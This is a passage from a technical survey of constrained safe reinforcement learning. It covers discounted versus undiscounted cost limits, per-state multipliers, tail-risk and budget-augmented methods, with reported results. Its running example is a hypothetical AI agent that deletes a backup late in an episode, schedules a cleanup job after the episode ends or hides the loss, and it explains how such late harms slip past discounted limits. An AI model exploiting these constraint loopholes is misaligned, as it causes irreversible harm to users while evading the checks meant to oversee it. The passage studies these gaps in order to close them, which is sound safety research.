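Both constrained methods improved safe success on the shorter tasks, but not consistently on the Long ones. On obstacle layouts that didn't appear in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA averaged 49.6 and 49.5 percent. On the Long tasks with those layouts, SafeDojo reached 26.5 percent and SafeVLA 19.0, compared with 24.0 for the starting model. A safety constraint that works in shorter episodes may therefore gain little in longer ones. This isn't direct evidence about late costs, because Long tasks are harder for many reasons and the results don't show when the collisions happened.

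Only part of SafeDojo's advantage comes from the constraint. WMPO, another method that trains in a world model but has no safety cost, averaged 44.9 percent. On one task, removing SafeDojo's safety network reduced safe success from 48 to 38 percent, while holding the multiplier constant reduced it only to 46.

The starting value of $\nu$ mattered much more than its adjustment. On the same task, safe success was 38 percent with an initial value of 0.1, 58 percent with 0.2 and 26 percent with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, too few to correct a poor initial value. A developer with a small budget may therefore have to tune $\nu$ almost like a fixed penalty.

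SafeDojo handles the shortage of harmful examples by training its safety network on 750 simulated episodes with collisions and 750 without for each group of tasks. The network's score for telling contact steps from others was 0.97 on the Spatial tasks and 0.91 on the Long ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper warns that the world model's errors can accumulate over an episode, making cost estimates less reliable over long horizons. SafeDojo's predictions are therefore likely to be weakest for late harms.

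### A warning signal that gave no warning

In many driving simulators, a car incurs a cost only when it collides. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, could provide an earlier signal without further training. At each step, they added a bonus to the reward based on CLIP's score for descriptions of safe driving. They used its average score for dangerous driving in the update of $\nu$.

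The table shows the percentage of test episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit of 25, which the study counts as catastrophes.

| Environment | PPO-Lagrangian | With image scores |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Bullet, car task | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The improvement on the hard setting held up across ten training runs, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points. Part of it may come from cars that did less. In 28.6 percent of the episodes with image scores, the car incurred no cost but also earned very little return, compared with 5.2 percent for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. The study found no explanation for why catastrophes became more common on the easy setting.

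Tetteh and Fleming tested whether danger scores gave advance warning of collisions in a racing simulator. A useful score would be higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation, all the image scores fell between 0.15 and 0.50, so if anything they were lower before a collision. None of the tested cars completed the first stage of the track, and those with lower costs had mostly driven shorter distances. They didn't measure advance warning on MetaDrive, so they can't say what caused the improvement there.

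The image scores also had almost no effect on the multiplier. Removing them from the recorded updates changed $\nu$ by at most 0.0004. Their weight was small, but a larger weight wouldn't have produced a warning, because the update averages over all the episodes in a training round and so discards the order of events. Even a perfect danger signal, averaged this way, would act only like a slightly different cost limit. To influence a decision before the harm, the signal would have to enter the advantages of individual steps.

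## Undiscounted safety costs

A developer who records harm as a separate cost can keep $\gamma$ below 1 for the reward and set $\gamma_c$ to 1 for the cost. The deletion then adds 1 to the total cost whenever it happens in the episode, and discounting still reduces the noise in the reward estimates. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the standard limit on expected cost with a $\gamma_c$ strictly below 1, but notes that the main ideas extend to undiscounted costs. Other papers, such as *CSPO* and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use the same discount factor for reward and cost.

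### Converting a limit on violations

People tend to state safety limits without discounting, for example as 25 violations in 1,000 steps. An algorithm that measures discounted cost needs a limit in the same units. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the conversion for an episode of $N$ steps:

$$d = \text{rate} \times \frac{1-\gamma_c^N}{1-\gamma_c}$$

They allowed dangerous actions in 10 percent of steps. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, this gives a discounted limit of 10. The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode.

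If they aren't, the converted limit can permit far more harm than the original, or far less. A limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 at $\gamma_c = 0.99$:

| When the policy violates | Violations | Discounted cost | Meets the limit of 25 | Meets the converted limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in 2.5 percent of steps | 25 on average | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| At each of the first 3 steps | 3 | 2.97 | yes | no |
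| At each of the last 100 steps | 100 | 0.0075 | no | yes |
| At each of the last 633 steps | 633 | 2.50 | no | yes |

Any violation after about step 230 counts for less than the conversion assumes. The running example has the same problem on a smaller scale. With a limit of 0.02 deletions per episode and a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the converted limit is 0.0074. An agent that deletes the backup at turn 40 in 5 percent of its episodes has a discounted cost of 0.0068, so it passes even though it deletes the backup two and a half times as often as the original limit allows.

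A trained policy will not necessarily exploit this flaw in the constraint as stated. As long as the multiplier $\nu$ is above zero, the usual policy update still counts the full immediate cost of a violation at step 950, and many implementations adjust $\nu$ using the undiscounted cost. The risk is greatest when an implementation adjusts $\nu$ using the discounted cost instead.

The agents that Ma and colleagues trained with the converted limit took dangerous actions in 6.4 and 6.1 percent of steps on two Safety Gym tasks, well under the permitted 10 percent. Hazards in those tasks can appear at any time, so the agents had no special reason to delay violations until the end of an episode. The method also applies the limit to states drawn from throughout the episode. If a policy commits a violation at each of the last 100 steps, its discounted cost measured from the first of those steps is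 63, which is high enough for this check to catch.

### Removing the discount from Q-learning

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested both settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The cost was the total torque on the robot's joints, a stand-in for motor wear, with early and late steps counted equally. All the methods learned offline, from recorded episodes. The two safety baselines, BCQ-L and CPQ, use Q-learning, which estimates each action's value partly from its own predictions for the next state. BCQ-L adds a Lagrange multiplier, and CPQ penalizes actions that a safety critic rates as unsafe.

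The table gives the average cost of the trained policies on three datasets. The last column is a model trained without a cost limit.

| Dataset | $\gamma_c$ | Limit | SaFormer | BCQ-L | CPQ | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 400 | 399 | 422 | 401 | 442 |
| Medium-replay | 0.99 | 400 | 397 | 418 | 410 | 436 |
| Medium-expert | 0.99 | 400 | 395 | 425 | 394 | 430 |
| Medium | 1 | 4,490 | 4,487 | 4,530 | 4,548 | 4,532 |
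| Medium-replay | 1 | 4,300 | 4,290 | 4,444 | 4,408 | 4,449 |
| Medium-expert | 1 | 4,300 | 4,297 | 4,469 | 4,370 | 4,479 |

Without discounting, both Q-learning methods broke all three limits, and the paper describes them as extremely unstable. BCQ-L had already broken all three with a discount factor of 0.99, so removing the discount can't fully explain the violations. But BCQ-L closed 16 to 51 percent of the gap between the unconstrained model's cost and the limit at 0.99, and only 3 to 6 percent at 1, where the limit had almost stopped affecting its behavior. By this measure, CPQ also did worse without discounting on every dataset.

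SaFormer stayed within the limit in all six cases. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it receives the cost limit and the remaining budget as inputs. At each step it proposes several actions. For each action, a second transformer predicts the cost from that step to the end of the episode, and the system discards any action predicted to exceed the remaining budget. The second transformer learned from the costs that followed in the recorded episodes, so its targets didn't depend on its own predictions. Without this check, the policy broke the limit in 55.6 percent of the tests. The result therefore supports combining learning from complete episodes with a check at run time, which is a larger change than adjusting the discount factor.

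### Why undiscounted costs are harder to learn

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to Q-learning without testing the cause, but the mathematics suggests a possible explanation. When a cost critic bootstraps, its target includes its own prediction for the next state, multiplied by $\gamma_c$. If that prediction is wrong by $e$, the target is wrong by $\gamma_c e$. When $\gamma_c$ is below 1, this error shrinks with each update. Such an update is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point. When $\gamma_c = 1$, the error carried into the target does not shrink.

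New errors can therefore accumulate further. If every target adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total can't exceed 1 at a discount factor of 0.99, but it reaches 10 over 1,000 undiscounted steps. Q-learning is prone to such one-sided errors because a policy that chooses actions by predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates.

Removing the discount also increases variance. If the costs at 1,000 steps are independent and equally noisy, their undiscounted sum has about 20 times the variance of their sum discounted at 0.99. The immediate effect of a single violation is still 1, so it is harder to detect against the noise.

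If the episode has a fixed end, the cost after the last step is zero, so a critic with a separate, exact entry for every state and time step could compute every value correctly by working backward from the end. A neural network doesn't have this guarantee because an update for one step also changes its predictions for others.

### Limiting the average cost per step

If a task has no end, an undiscounted total may be infinite. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, limit the long-run average instead:

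$$J_C(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t\right] \le d$$

They argue that discounted costs lead algorithms toward policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. In their method, the critic predicts how far future costs will rise above or fall below the average:

$$\bar V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(c_t - J_C(\pi)\big)\ \middle|\ s_1 = s\right]$$

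Subtracting the average cost at each step keeps this sum finite without a discount. Over 1,000 steps with an average cost of 0.025, for example, the subtraction removes the 25 expected violations and leaves only the effect of the starting state.

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 in CPO would remove the discounting but also void CPO's guarantee, which limits how much worse an update can make the policy. The bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Agnihotri and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

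The ACPO paper compares the method with CPO and others at a discount factor of 0.999 on simulated robot and traffic tasks, with five runs each. When a four-legged robot had to gather objects, ACPO's average reward was 41.1 percent higher than CPO's, and ACPO met the cost limit. It had more violations on the two tasks with the largest state spaces, though it still did better than the other methods. ACPO also changes how the policy recovers after exceeding the limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) had already described an average-cost version of CPO with its own cost critic.

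An average-cost limit, like an average penalty in the reward, suits recurring harms but not a lost backup. The theory behind ACPO also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. That assumption fails if nobody can restore the backup, because the agent can never return to a state in which the backup exists.

### Critics for a fixed horizon

For tasks that do end, Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the undiscounted total. They give the policy and the cost critic separate parameters for each time step, so a prediction for turn 10 can differ from one for turn 40 even in the same state. If $\hat W_h$ is the critic for step $h$, its error is

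$$\xi_h = c_h + \hat W_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \hat W_h(s_h)$$

The formula has no discount factor. Each step's critic learns from the next step's critic, except at the last step, where the target contains no prediction. Errors therefore can't feed back into the critic they came from, although they can still accumulate from step to step. The multiplier's updates depend on the cost predicted at the first step. Guin and Bhatnagar prove that the method converges if the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. They report that it met the cost limit in a small grid world where methods designed for endless tasks did not.

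Separate parameters for each of 10,000 tokens would be impractical, and even 50 sets would leave little data to train each one. A single critic that takes the remaining time as an input is a practical substitute. Pardo and colleagues showed that such an input helps ordinary PPO most when there is no discount. A developer could give the number of remaining turns to the cost critic but not to the agent, so that the agent couldn't use this input to learn when penalties stop.

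A fixed horizon also removes the need for a discount in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to compute the states from which a system can stay safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) extends the horizon in stages and passes undiscounted values backward. According to the paper, discounting can still help in tasks with a goal, because it gives a denser signal and rewards reaching the goal sooner.

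Another way to keep an undiscounted total is to add the cost so far to the agent's state, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does.

### Raising the discount during training

Reachability methods usually predict the worst future moment instead of a total. Let $\ell(s)$ be positive when a state is unsafe and negative when it is safe. For a fixed policy without randomness, the safety value is the highest $\ell$ that lies ahead:

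$$V(s_t) = \max\{\ell(s_t),\ V(s_{t+1})\}$$

This update isn't a contraction either. A critic that predicts 5 everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly if $\ell$ never exceeds 5, even if nothing unsafe ever happens. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain, a common remedy is to add a discount factor and raise it toward 1 during training:

$$V(s_t) = (1-\gamma_c)\,\ell(s_t) + \gamma_c \max\{\ell(s_t),\ V(s_{t+1})\}$$

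As with rewards, $\gamma_c$ can stand for the chance of continuing, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) also gives this interpretation. But the discount changes what the value means. Suppose $\ell$ is −1 until the deletion and +1 when it happens. A perfect critic then predicts $2\gamma_c^k - 1$ when the deletion is $k$ turns away, and a positive value signals danger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is positive only in the last 6 turns before the deletion, while with 0.99 it is positive in the last 68. At turn 10, with 30 turns to go, the critic with the 0.9 discount would classify the situation as safe.

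El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues make the same criticism of some discounted formulations in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), and propose a version that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the usual discounted solution as a good approximation but not exact.

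Raising the discount factor doesn't make a critic learn about distant harms if each update looks only one step ahead. Chen and colleagues trained critics to predict when a simulated humanoid robot would fall or be hit by an obstacle, and measured how much of the time before the violation the critic's warning covered. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps in each update, $1/(1-\lambda)$ on average, and uses the worst moment observed in that stretch.

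| Critic's training target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discount raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| One step, $\lambda = 0$ | 26.4 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| About 2 steps, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.5 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| About 100 steps, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 99.98 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Worst moment of the whole recorded episode | 99.99 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

The figures are percentages. The version with $\lambda = 0$ uses the critic's next prediction with probability 0.99, which on average has the same effect as a constant discount factor of 0.99. So the schedule did no better than a constant factor, but a longer look-ahead made a large difference. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, so the one-step critics might have improved with more training.

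On a real robot, the long look-ahead still beat the discount schedule, by 80.9 to 62.1 percent on flat ground and by 73.6 to 13.5 percent with moving obstacles. A two-step look-ahead did slightly better than the long one on flat ground, at 84.3 percent, possibly because noisy sensors made distant events harder to predict. The robot's policy was fixed in all these tests, so they measure how well a critic can learn to anticipate harm but don't test whether a policy trained with that critic would be safer.

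### What remains for language-model episodes

Language-model episodes have length limits, and many setups use no discount. GRPO with a total cost per episode already has $\gamma_c = 1$, and it has no critic that undiscounted costs could destabilize. A limit of 0.02 deletions per episode then applies to actual deletions without conversion. Removing the discount on costs matters most for setups like the one in *VETTA*, where the discount factor is 0.95 between turns.

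PPO with a cost critic can also avoid most of the instability if the critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, as Yuan and colleagues' reward critic did. The cost critic then learns from the total cost that followed each turn. Chen and colleagues treat training on whole episodes as an ideal baseline because a robot's operation seldom divides into complete episodes, but an agent's tasks often do.

Even with an undiscounted cost, the policy's $\lambda$ still limits how far back an observed deletion affects the credit assigned to earlier actions, and the cost critic still has few examples of rare harms to learn from.

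Setting $\gamma_c$ to 1 also gives no weight to anything that happens after the last step. If the agent schedules the cleanup job to run an hour after it finishes, the recorded cost is zero at any discount factor. Guin and Bhatnagar's formulation can account for such harms through a terminal cost, which depends on the state in which the episode ends. A developer could use it to penalize a deletion that is still scheduled at turn 50, if a final check looks for pending jobs.

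## Expected, per-state and almost-sure constraints

Setting $\gamma_c$ to 1 counts late harm in full, but a limit on expected cost still controls only the average, so one violation in every episode counts the same as ten violations in one episode out of ten. Stricter limits apply to the worst episodes, to each state or to every moment of an episode.

### Seven limits and two policies

$C$ is the total undiscounted cost of an episode, with a cost of 1 for each violation. Suppose tasks come in ten equally common kinds. Policy A breaks a rule once on every task, at turn 40. Policy B never breaks it on nine kinds of task, but on the tenth it breaks it at every turn from 31 to 40. Both policies average one violation per episode.

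| Limit on | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 1$ | passes | passes |
| Chance of any violation | $P(C > 0) \le 0.2$ | fails | passes |
| Tail risk | $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}(C) \le 1$ | passes | fails, at 10 |
| Expected cost at each turn | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le 0.2$ for every $t$ | fails at turn 40 | passes |
| Expected total from each starting state | $\mathbb{E}_s[C] \le 1$ for every $s$ | passes | fails on one kind of task |
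| Total cost, almost surely | $P(C \le 1) = 1$ | passes | fails |
| Cost at each turn, almost surely | $P(c_t = 0) = 1$ for every $t$ | fails | fails |

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The tail-risk measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which for $\alpha = 0.9$ is the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_q\left\{q + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-q)\big]\right\}$$

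The constraints in the table can't all be ranked from lenient to strict. A limit on the chance of any violation favors policy B, which concentrates its violations in a few episodes, while a limit on tail risk favors policy A, which spreads them out. A developer has to decide whether concentrated or spread-out violations are worse.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how several of these limits are related. The chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.02 on the expected number also keeps the chance of any violation at or below 2 percent. A limit on the chance doesn't put the same limit on the expected number, since policy B has a chance of 0.1 and an expected number of 1. For a single irreversible harm, such as deleting the backup in the running example, the two are equal, so a limit on the expected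 number is also a limit on the chance of harm, but it doesn't specify which states that harm can come from.

The survey also shows that a limit on the total is equivalent to a moving limit on each step. If costs are never negative,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} c_k \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t \le d - \sum_{k<t} c_k \ \text{ for every } t$$

The right-hand side is the budget that remains at step $t$. Under the same assumption, a total that ends within the limit was also within it at every earlier step, so an anytime constraint, which requires the running total to stay within the limit throughout, adds nothing unless costs can be negative. If deleting a backup counted as 1 and restoring it as −1, an agent that deleted it at turn 40 and restored it at turn 45 would end with a total of 0 but would exceed an anytime limit of 0 for five turns.

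According to the survey, constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. The survey recommends choosing between the two based on how much safety the problem requires.

### How small risks add up

A limit on each turn can sound strict and still allow frequent harm. If the agent has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation at every turn, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one violation in $T$ turns is

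$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^T$$

If an agent has an independent 0.1 percent chance of violating a constraint on each turn, the chance of at least one violation is about 5 percent over 50 turns and 63 percent over 1,000. To keep the risk at 5 percent over 1,000 turns, the developer would have to reduce the chance per turn to about 0.005 percent. A per-turn limit set for short episodes is much too lenient when the agent works on longer tasks.

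The formula assumes that the risk at each turn doesn't depend on earlier turns. If violations cluster in a few episodes, fewer episodes contain one. At 0.1 percent per turn, the share of 50-turn episodes with a violation could range from 0.1 percent, if every turn in those episodes is a violation, to 5 percent, if no episode has more than one.

### What an average lets through

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.02 deletions per episode. An agent that takes the deletion rights in half of its episodes can delete the backup in 4 percent of those and stay within the limit. If it takes the rights in only one of 50 episodes, it can delete the backup every time it holds them. The rarer a situation is, the less an average limit restricts what the agent does in it. This matters for late harms because a long episode can branch in many ways, so a particular situation at turn 40 may be rare.

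Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyze this problem through an example that Haviv published in 1996. The system may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where it can choose between a reward of \$10 per step and a reward of \$20 per step with 10 percent of its time in bad states. The \$20 option would meet the limit if the system started at $y$, but from the actual start it brings the average to 15 percent. The best permitted policy therefore takes the \$10 at $y$ because of the time the system might have spent in the other region, even though it has already avoided that region.

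This is called time inconsistency, because a plan that is optimal at the start stops being optimal when judged afresh partway through. Chong and colleagues show that the plan is still optimal at $y$ under a different limit. If the agent reaches $y$ with probability $q$ and has an expected cost of $W_{\text{other}}$ when it doesn't, the limit at $y$ becomes

$$\frac{d - (1-q)\,W_{\text{other}}}{q}$$

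In Haviv's example, this is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, much stricter than the original limit. It is far looser in another example from the same paper, where a person wants to be broke at most 30 percent of the time on average and will be broke 20 percent of the time after losing a lottery. With a 1 percent chance of winning, the limit after a win is $(0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2$. Nobody can be broke more than 100 percent of the time, so this limit restricts nothing, and the best policy is to squander the winnings.

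Chong and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy uses the same multiplier in every state it can reach. Each violation therefore carries the same penalty whenever it occurs, and a sixth violation is penalized no more than the first.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every episode. This rules out squandering the lottery winnings, but in his example it leaves no permitted policy, because half of the episodes break the limit whatever the system does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to consequences the agent controls. This means backups lost to a disk failure shouldn't count toward the agent's limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead derives a measure of "risk-to-go" that leads to time-consistent policies and resolves Haviv's example.

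### Putting the remaining budget in the state

An agent can't keep each episode within a limit if it doesn't track how much of the limit it has used. In a small example from *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, an agent either adds 1 to its total or stops at each step, and the goal is the highest total that doesn't exceed 1. If the limit applies only to the average total, without discounting, the best policy that doesn't observe the total continues with probability one half at each step. Half of its episodes then end at 0, and a quarter end at 2 or more. A policy that observes the total can stop at exactly 1 every time.

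Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build this into the training environment, so that any standard algorithm can learn to respect a limit in every episode. The method has four parts:

1. The agent starts with a safety budget $z_1 = d$.
2. After each step, the environment subtracts the cost and divides by the cost discount: $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma_c$.
3. The policy and the critic receive $z_t$ as an extra input.
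4. The agent gets its normal reward while the budget is not negative and a large penalty at each step afterward:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The division by $\gamma_c$ is needed because later costs count for less in a discounted total, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. This makes the method lenient toward late harms. Suppose a developer sets $d$ at 0.5 to rule out even one deletion. With $\gamma_c$ at 0.95 per turn, 39 harmless turns increase the budget to 3.7, enough to cover three deletions at turn 40. With $\gamma_c = 1$, the budget is still 0.5 at turn 40, and one deletion makes it negative. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 1 in all their Sauté experiments. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* tested discounted and undiscounted budgets in its own method and found the discounted one substantially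 worse.

The total penalty also depends on when the breach happens. By the formula above, a deletion at turn 40 leads to ten penalized turns, while a deletion at turn 50 leads to none, because the episode ends before the negative budget affects a reward. This makes no difference in the endless tasks that the theory assumes. In a task that ends, a developer should check the budget after each action, as the version of the formula in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* does. The penalty for a deletion on the last turn is then $n$.

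Sootla and colleagues prove that if $n$ is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the optimal policy meets the limit with probability one. Training has to use a finite $n$, which only approximates this guarantee. In one test, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to new violations, probably for numerical reasons.

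On a task where an arm swings a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms adapted in this way kept every test episode within the budget, while CPO and the methods with a multiplier did not. Each algorithm was tested on 100 episodes from each of five training runs. Even with no violations in 500 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, so such a test can't confirm that an algorithm stays within the budget with probability one. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes went over the budget, and a few others earned little reward because the agent prioritized safety. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training.

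Removing the budget from the agent's inputs had little effect on one pendulum task, where all test episodes started in nearly the same position. On another, with more varied starts, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused.

### When every violation looks equally bad

Once the budget runs out, Sauté RL gives a reward of $-n$ whatever the agent does. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that this makes all violations look equally bad, so the agent may learn little from them about how to improve. In the running example, an agent that has deleted one backup would get the same reward for reporting the loss, hiding it or deleting nine more.

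The paper describes an alternative from 2024, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, that makes the penalty proportional to the harm. Nothing happens while the total cost is within the budget. The step that exceeds it incurs a penalty for all the cost so far, and each later violation incurs its own:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \frac{\nu}{\gamma^{t-1}} \times \begin{cases} 0 & \text{within the budget} \\ c_1 + \dots + c_t & \text{at the step that exceeds it} \\ c_t & \text{at every later step} \end{cases}$$

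Dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ cancels the discount, so a violation at turn 40 counts as much as one at turn 1 when valued from the start. But the jump in the penalty at the limit is hard for a critic to learn. With a budget of two violations, the penalty for all three arrives only at the third, so the critic has to learn from that penalty that the first two contributed.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* instead leaves the reward unchanged and limits the expected amount by which the cost exceeds a budget $b$:

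$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - b)\big] \le 0$$

With a budget of 1, policy A has no excess, and policy B has an average excess of 0.9. Very safe episodes can't offset harmful ones, because costs below the budget count as zero excess. A multiplier enforces the limit, and the cost critic predicts the whole distribution of future costs, not just their average. In practice, the method allows the average excess to be slightly above zero.

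The paper tested the parts of this method on a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car drives past hazards to a goal. The budget was 25, and each row covers 5,000 episodes from five training runs.

| Limit on | Agent sees its budget | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | no | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
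| Excess cost | yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost, trained on many budgets | yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

With a limit on average cost, the car satisfied the constraint comfortably but still went over the budget in almost a third of its episodes. Showing it the budget didn't help until the limit was replaced with a stricter one, which reduced the return by about 18 percent. Training on many budgets recovered some of that return and lets a developer choose the budget after training, but more episodes went over it. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee for the full method, and the task is very different from a language-model agent's work. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that an acceptable average can hide many bad episodes.

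### Multipliers that depend on the state

The feasible actor-critic method of Ma and colleagues replaces the single multiplier, which can't target particular states, with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier $\nu(s)$. The expected future cost must then be within the limit from every starting state where some policy can keep it there. Training raises $\nu(s)$ where the predicted cost exceeds the limit and lowers it elsewhere.

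In the running example, the multiplier could be high when the agent holds the deletion rights at turn 39 and near zero when it doesn't. If the limit of 0.02 also applied in the state where the agent holds the rights, it could delete the backup in at most 2 percent of the episodes that reach that state, however rare those episodes are.

In a doomed state, such as one where the cleanup job is already running, no policy can meet the limit, so $\nu(s)$ keeps rising. Ma and colleagues therefore treat any multiplier above a chosen threshold as a sign that the state is doomed. In one test, the multiplier was above the threshold while moving blocks hemmed in a robot, and it fell once the blocks moved away.

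A test episode counted as dangerous if more than 10 percent of its steps were unsafe. On a button-pressing task, the method had 3 dangerous episodes out of 100, compared with 52 to 73 for CPO and two methods with a single multiplier. On a driving task, it had 8, compared with 47 to 77 for the other methods. The robot also earned less reward than with any of the other methods, by 9 to 33 percent on the first task and 32 to 60 percent on the second. Its average rate of unsafe steps was well below the limit, so general caution may explain part of the improvement. The method also uses a different base algorithm from the other methods.

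The limit for each state still applies to an average. If a tenth of the episodes from a state have ten violations each and the rest have none, the state's expected cost is 1, the same as if every episode had one violation.

### Estimating the chance of any future violation

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the probability $\phi(s)$ that a violation lies ahead:

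$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(s')]\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the running example, $\phi$ is 0.05 at the start, 0.1 once the agent holds the rights and 1 when it deletes the backup. For a harm that can happen only once, this is the same prediction that an undiscounted cost critic makes. The two differ for repeated harms. On the one kind of task where policy B misbehaves, $\phi$ is 1 and the expected cost is 10.

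In this method, the agent's objective depends on $\phi^*$, the estimate for the safest possible policy. Where $\phi^*$ is near 0, the agent maximizes reward subject to zero expected cost. Where it is near 1, the agent ignores reward and minimizes further violations. An agent that has started the cleanup job by mistake would therefore still have a reason to limit the damage.

If the limit on discounted cost is exactly zero, even a violation as late as turn 40 breaks it, because a discounted sum of nonnegative costs is zero only if every cost is zero. Discounting can still make the violation hard to learn from. Ganai and colleagues train both the cost critic and the estimate of $\phi^*$ with a discount factor slightly below 1, which shrinks a distant risk just as it shrinks a distant penalty.

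On simulated robots and drones, the method generally earned the most reward of the safety methods tested, with few or no violations. When another safety method earned more, it had several times as many violations. Giving PPO-Lagrangian a limit of zero produced few violations but almost no reward, so a strict limit alone wasn't enough. The method was also sensitive to how fast the estimate of $\phi^*$ was learned, and both faster and slower learning made the robots too cautious.

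### When strict limits are hard to meet

Strict limits can make a problem hard to solve even when it is fully known. A developer who knows every transition probability can use linear programming to efficiently find the best policy under a limit on expected cost. But if the limit must hold at every moment, the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. If each step offers one item, which the agent can take for a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, the best policy is to take the most valuable selection that fits the budget. No known method finds that selection quickly in every large case.

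With two limits, even finding a permitted policy can be hard. Suppose the agent must store each of many files on one of two disks, and each disk holds half of the total. A permitted policy exists only if the files can be divided into two groups with the same total size, which is another problem with no known efficient general solution. These difficulties come from costs of many different sizes. If the cost is instead a count of deletions and the limit is 3, the agent only has to track whether it has made 0, 1, 2, 3 or more than 3 deletions.

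A language model gives every token some probability, so any command the agent could write remains possible unless a sampling rule excludes it. Training can make a deletion extremely unlikely, but reducing its probability to exactly zero requires blocking the command.

A developer could do this during decoding. The system would track the remaining budget, generate several continuations and discard any that would exceed it, much as SaFormer discards actions whose predicted cost is too high. The result would be safe with probability one only under strong assumptions. The cost model must detect every violation before it takes effect, including harm caused by a tool's response. At least one permitted continuation, such as stopping to ask the user, must always exist, and the system must be able to find it. If a violation has a 0.1 percent chance per turn of getting past the filter, the risk of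 at least one violation over 1,000 turns is again 63 percent.

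## Weighting the safety loss by position

A developer can also change the training loss itself by giving some positions in the model's output more weight than others. Most research on position in safety training concerns single responses, and its best-tested weights protect the first few tokens. The obvious remedy for a late penalty that has too little effect on training seems to be the opposite, raising the weight of late positions.

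### Safety in the first few tokens

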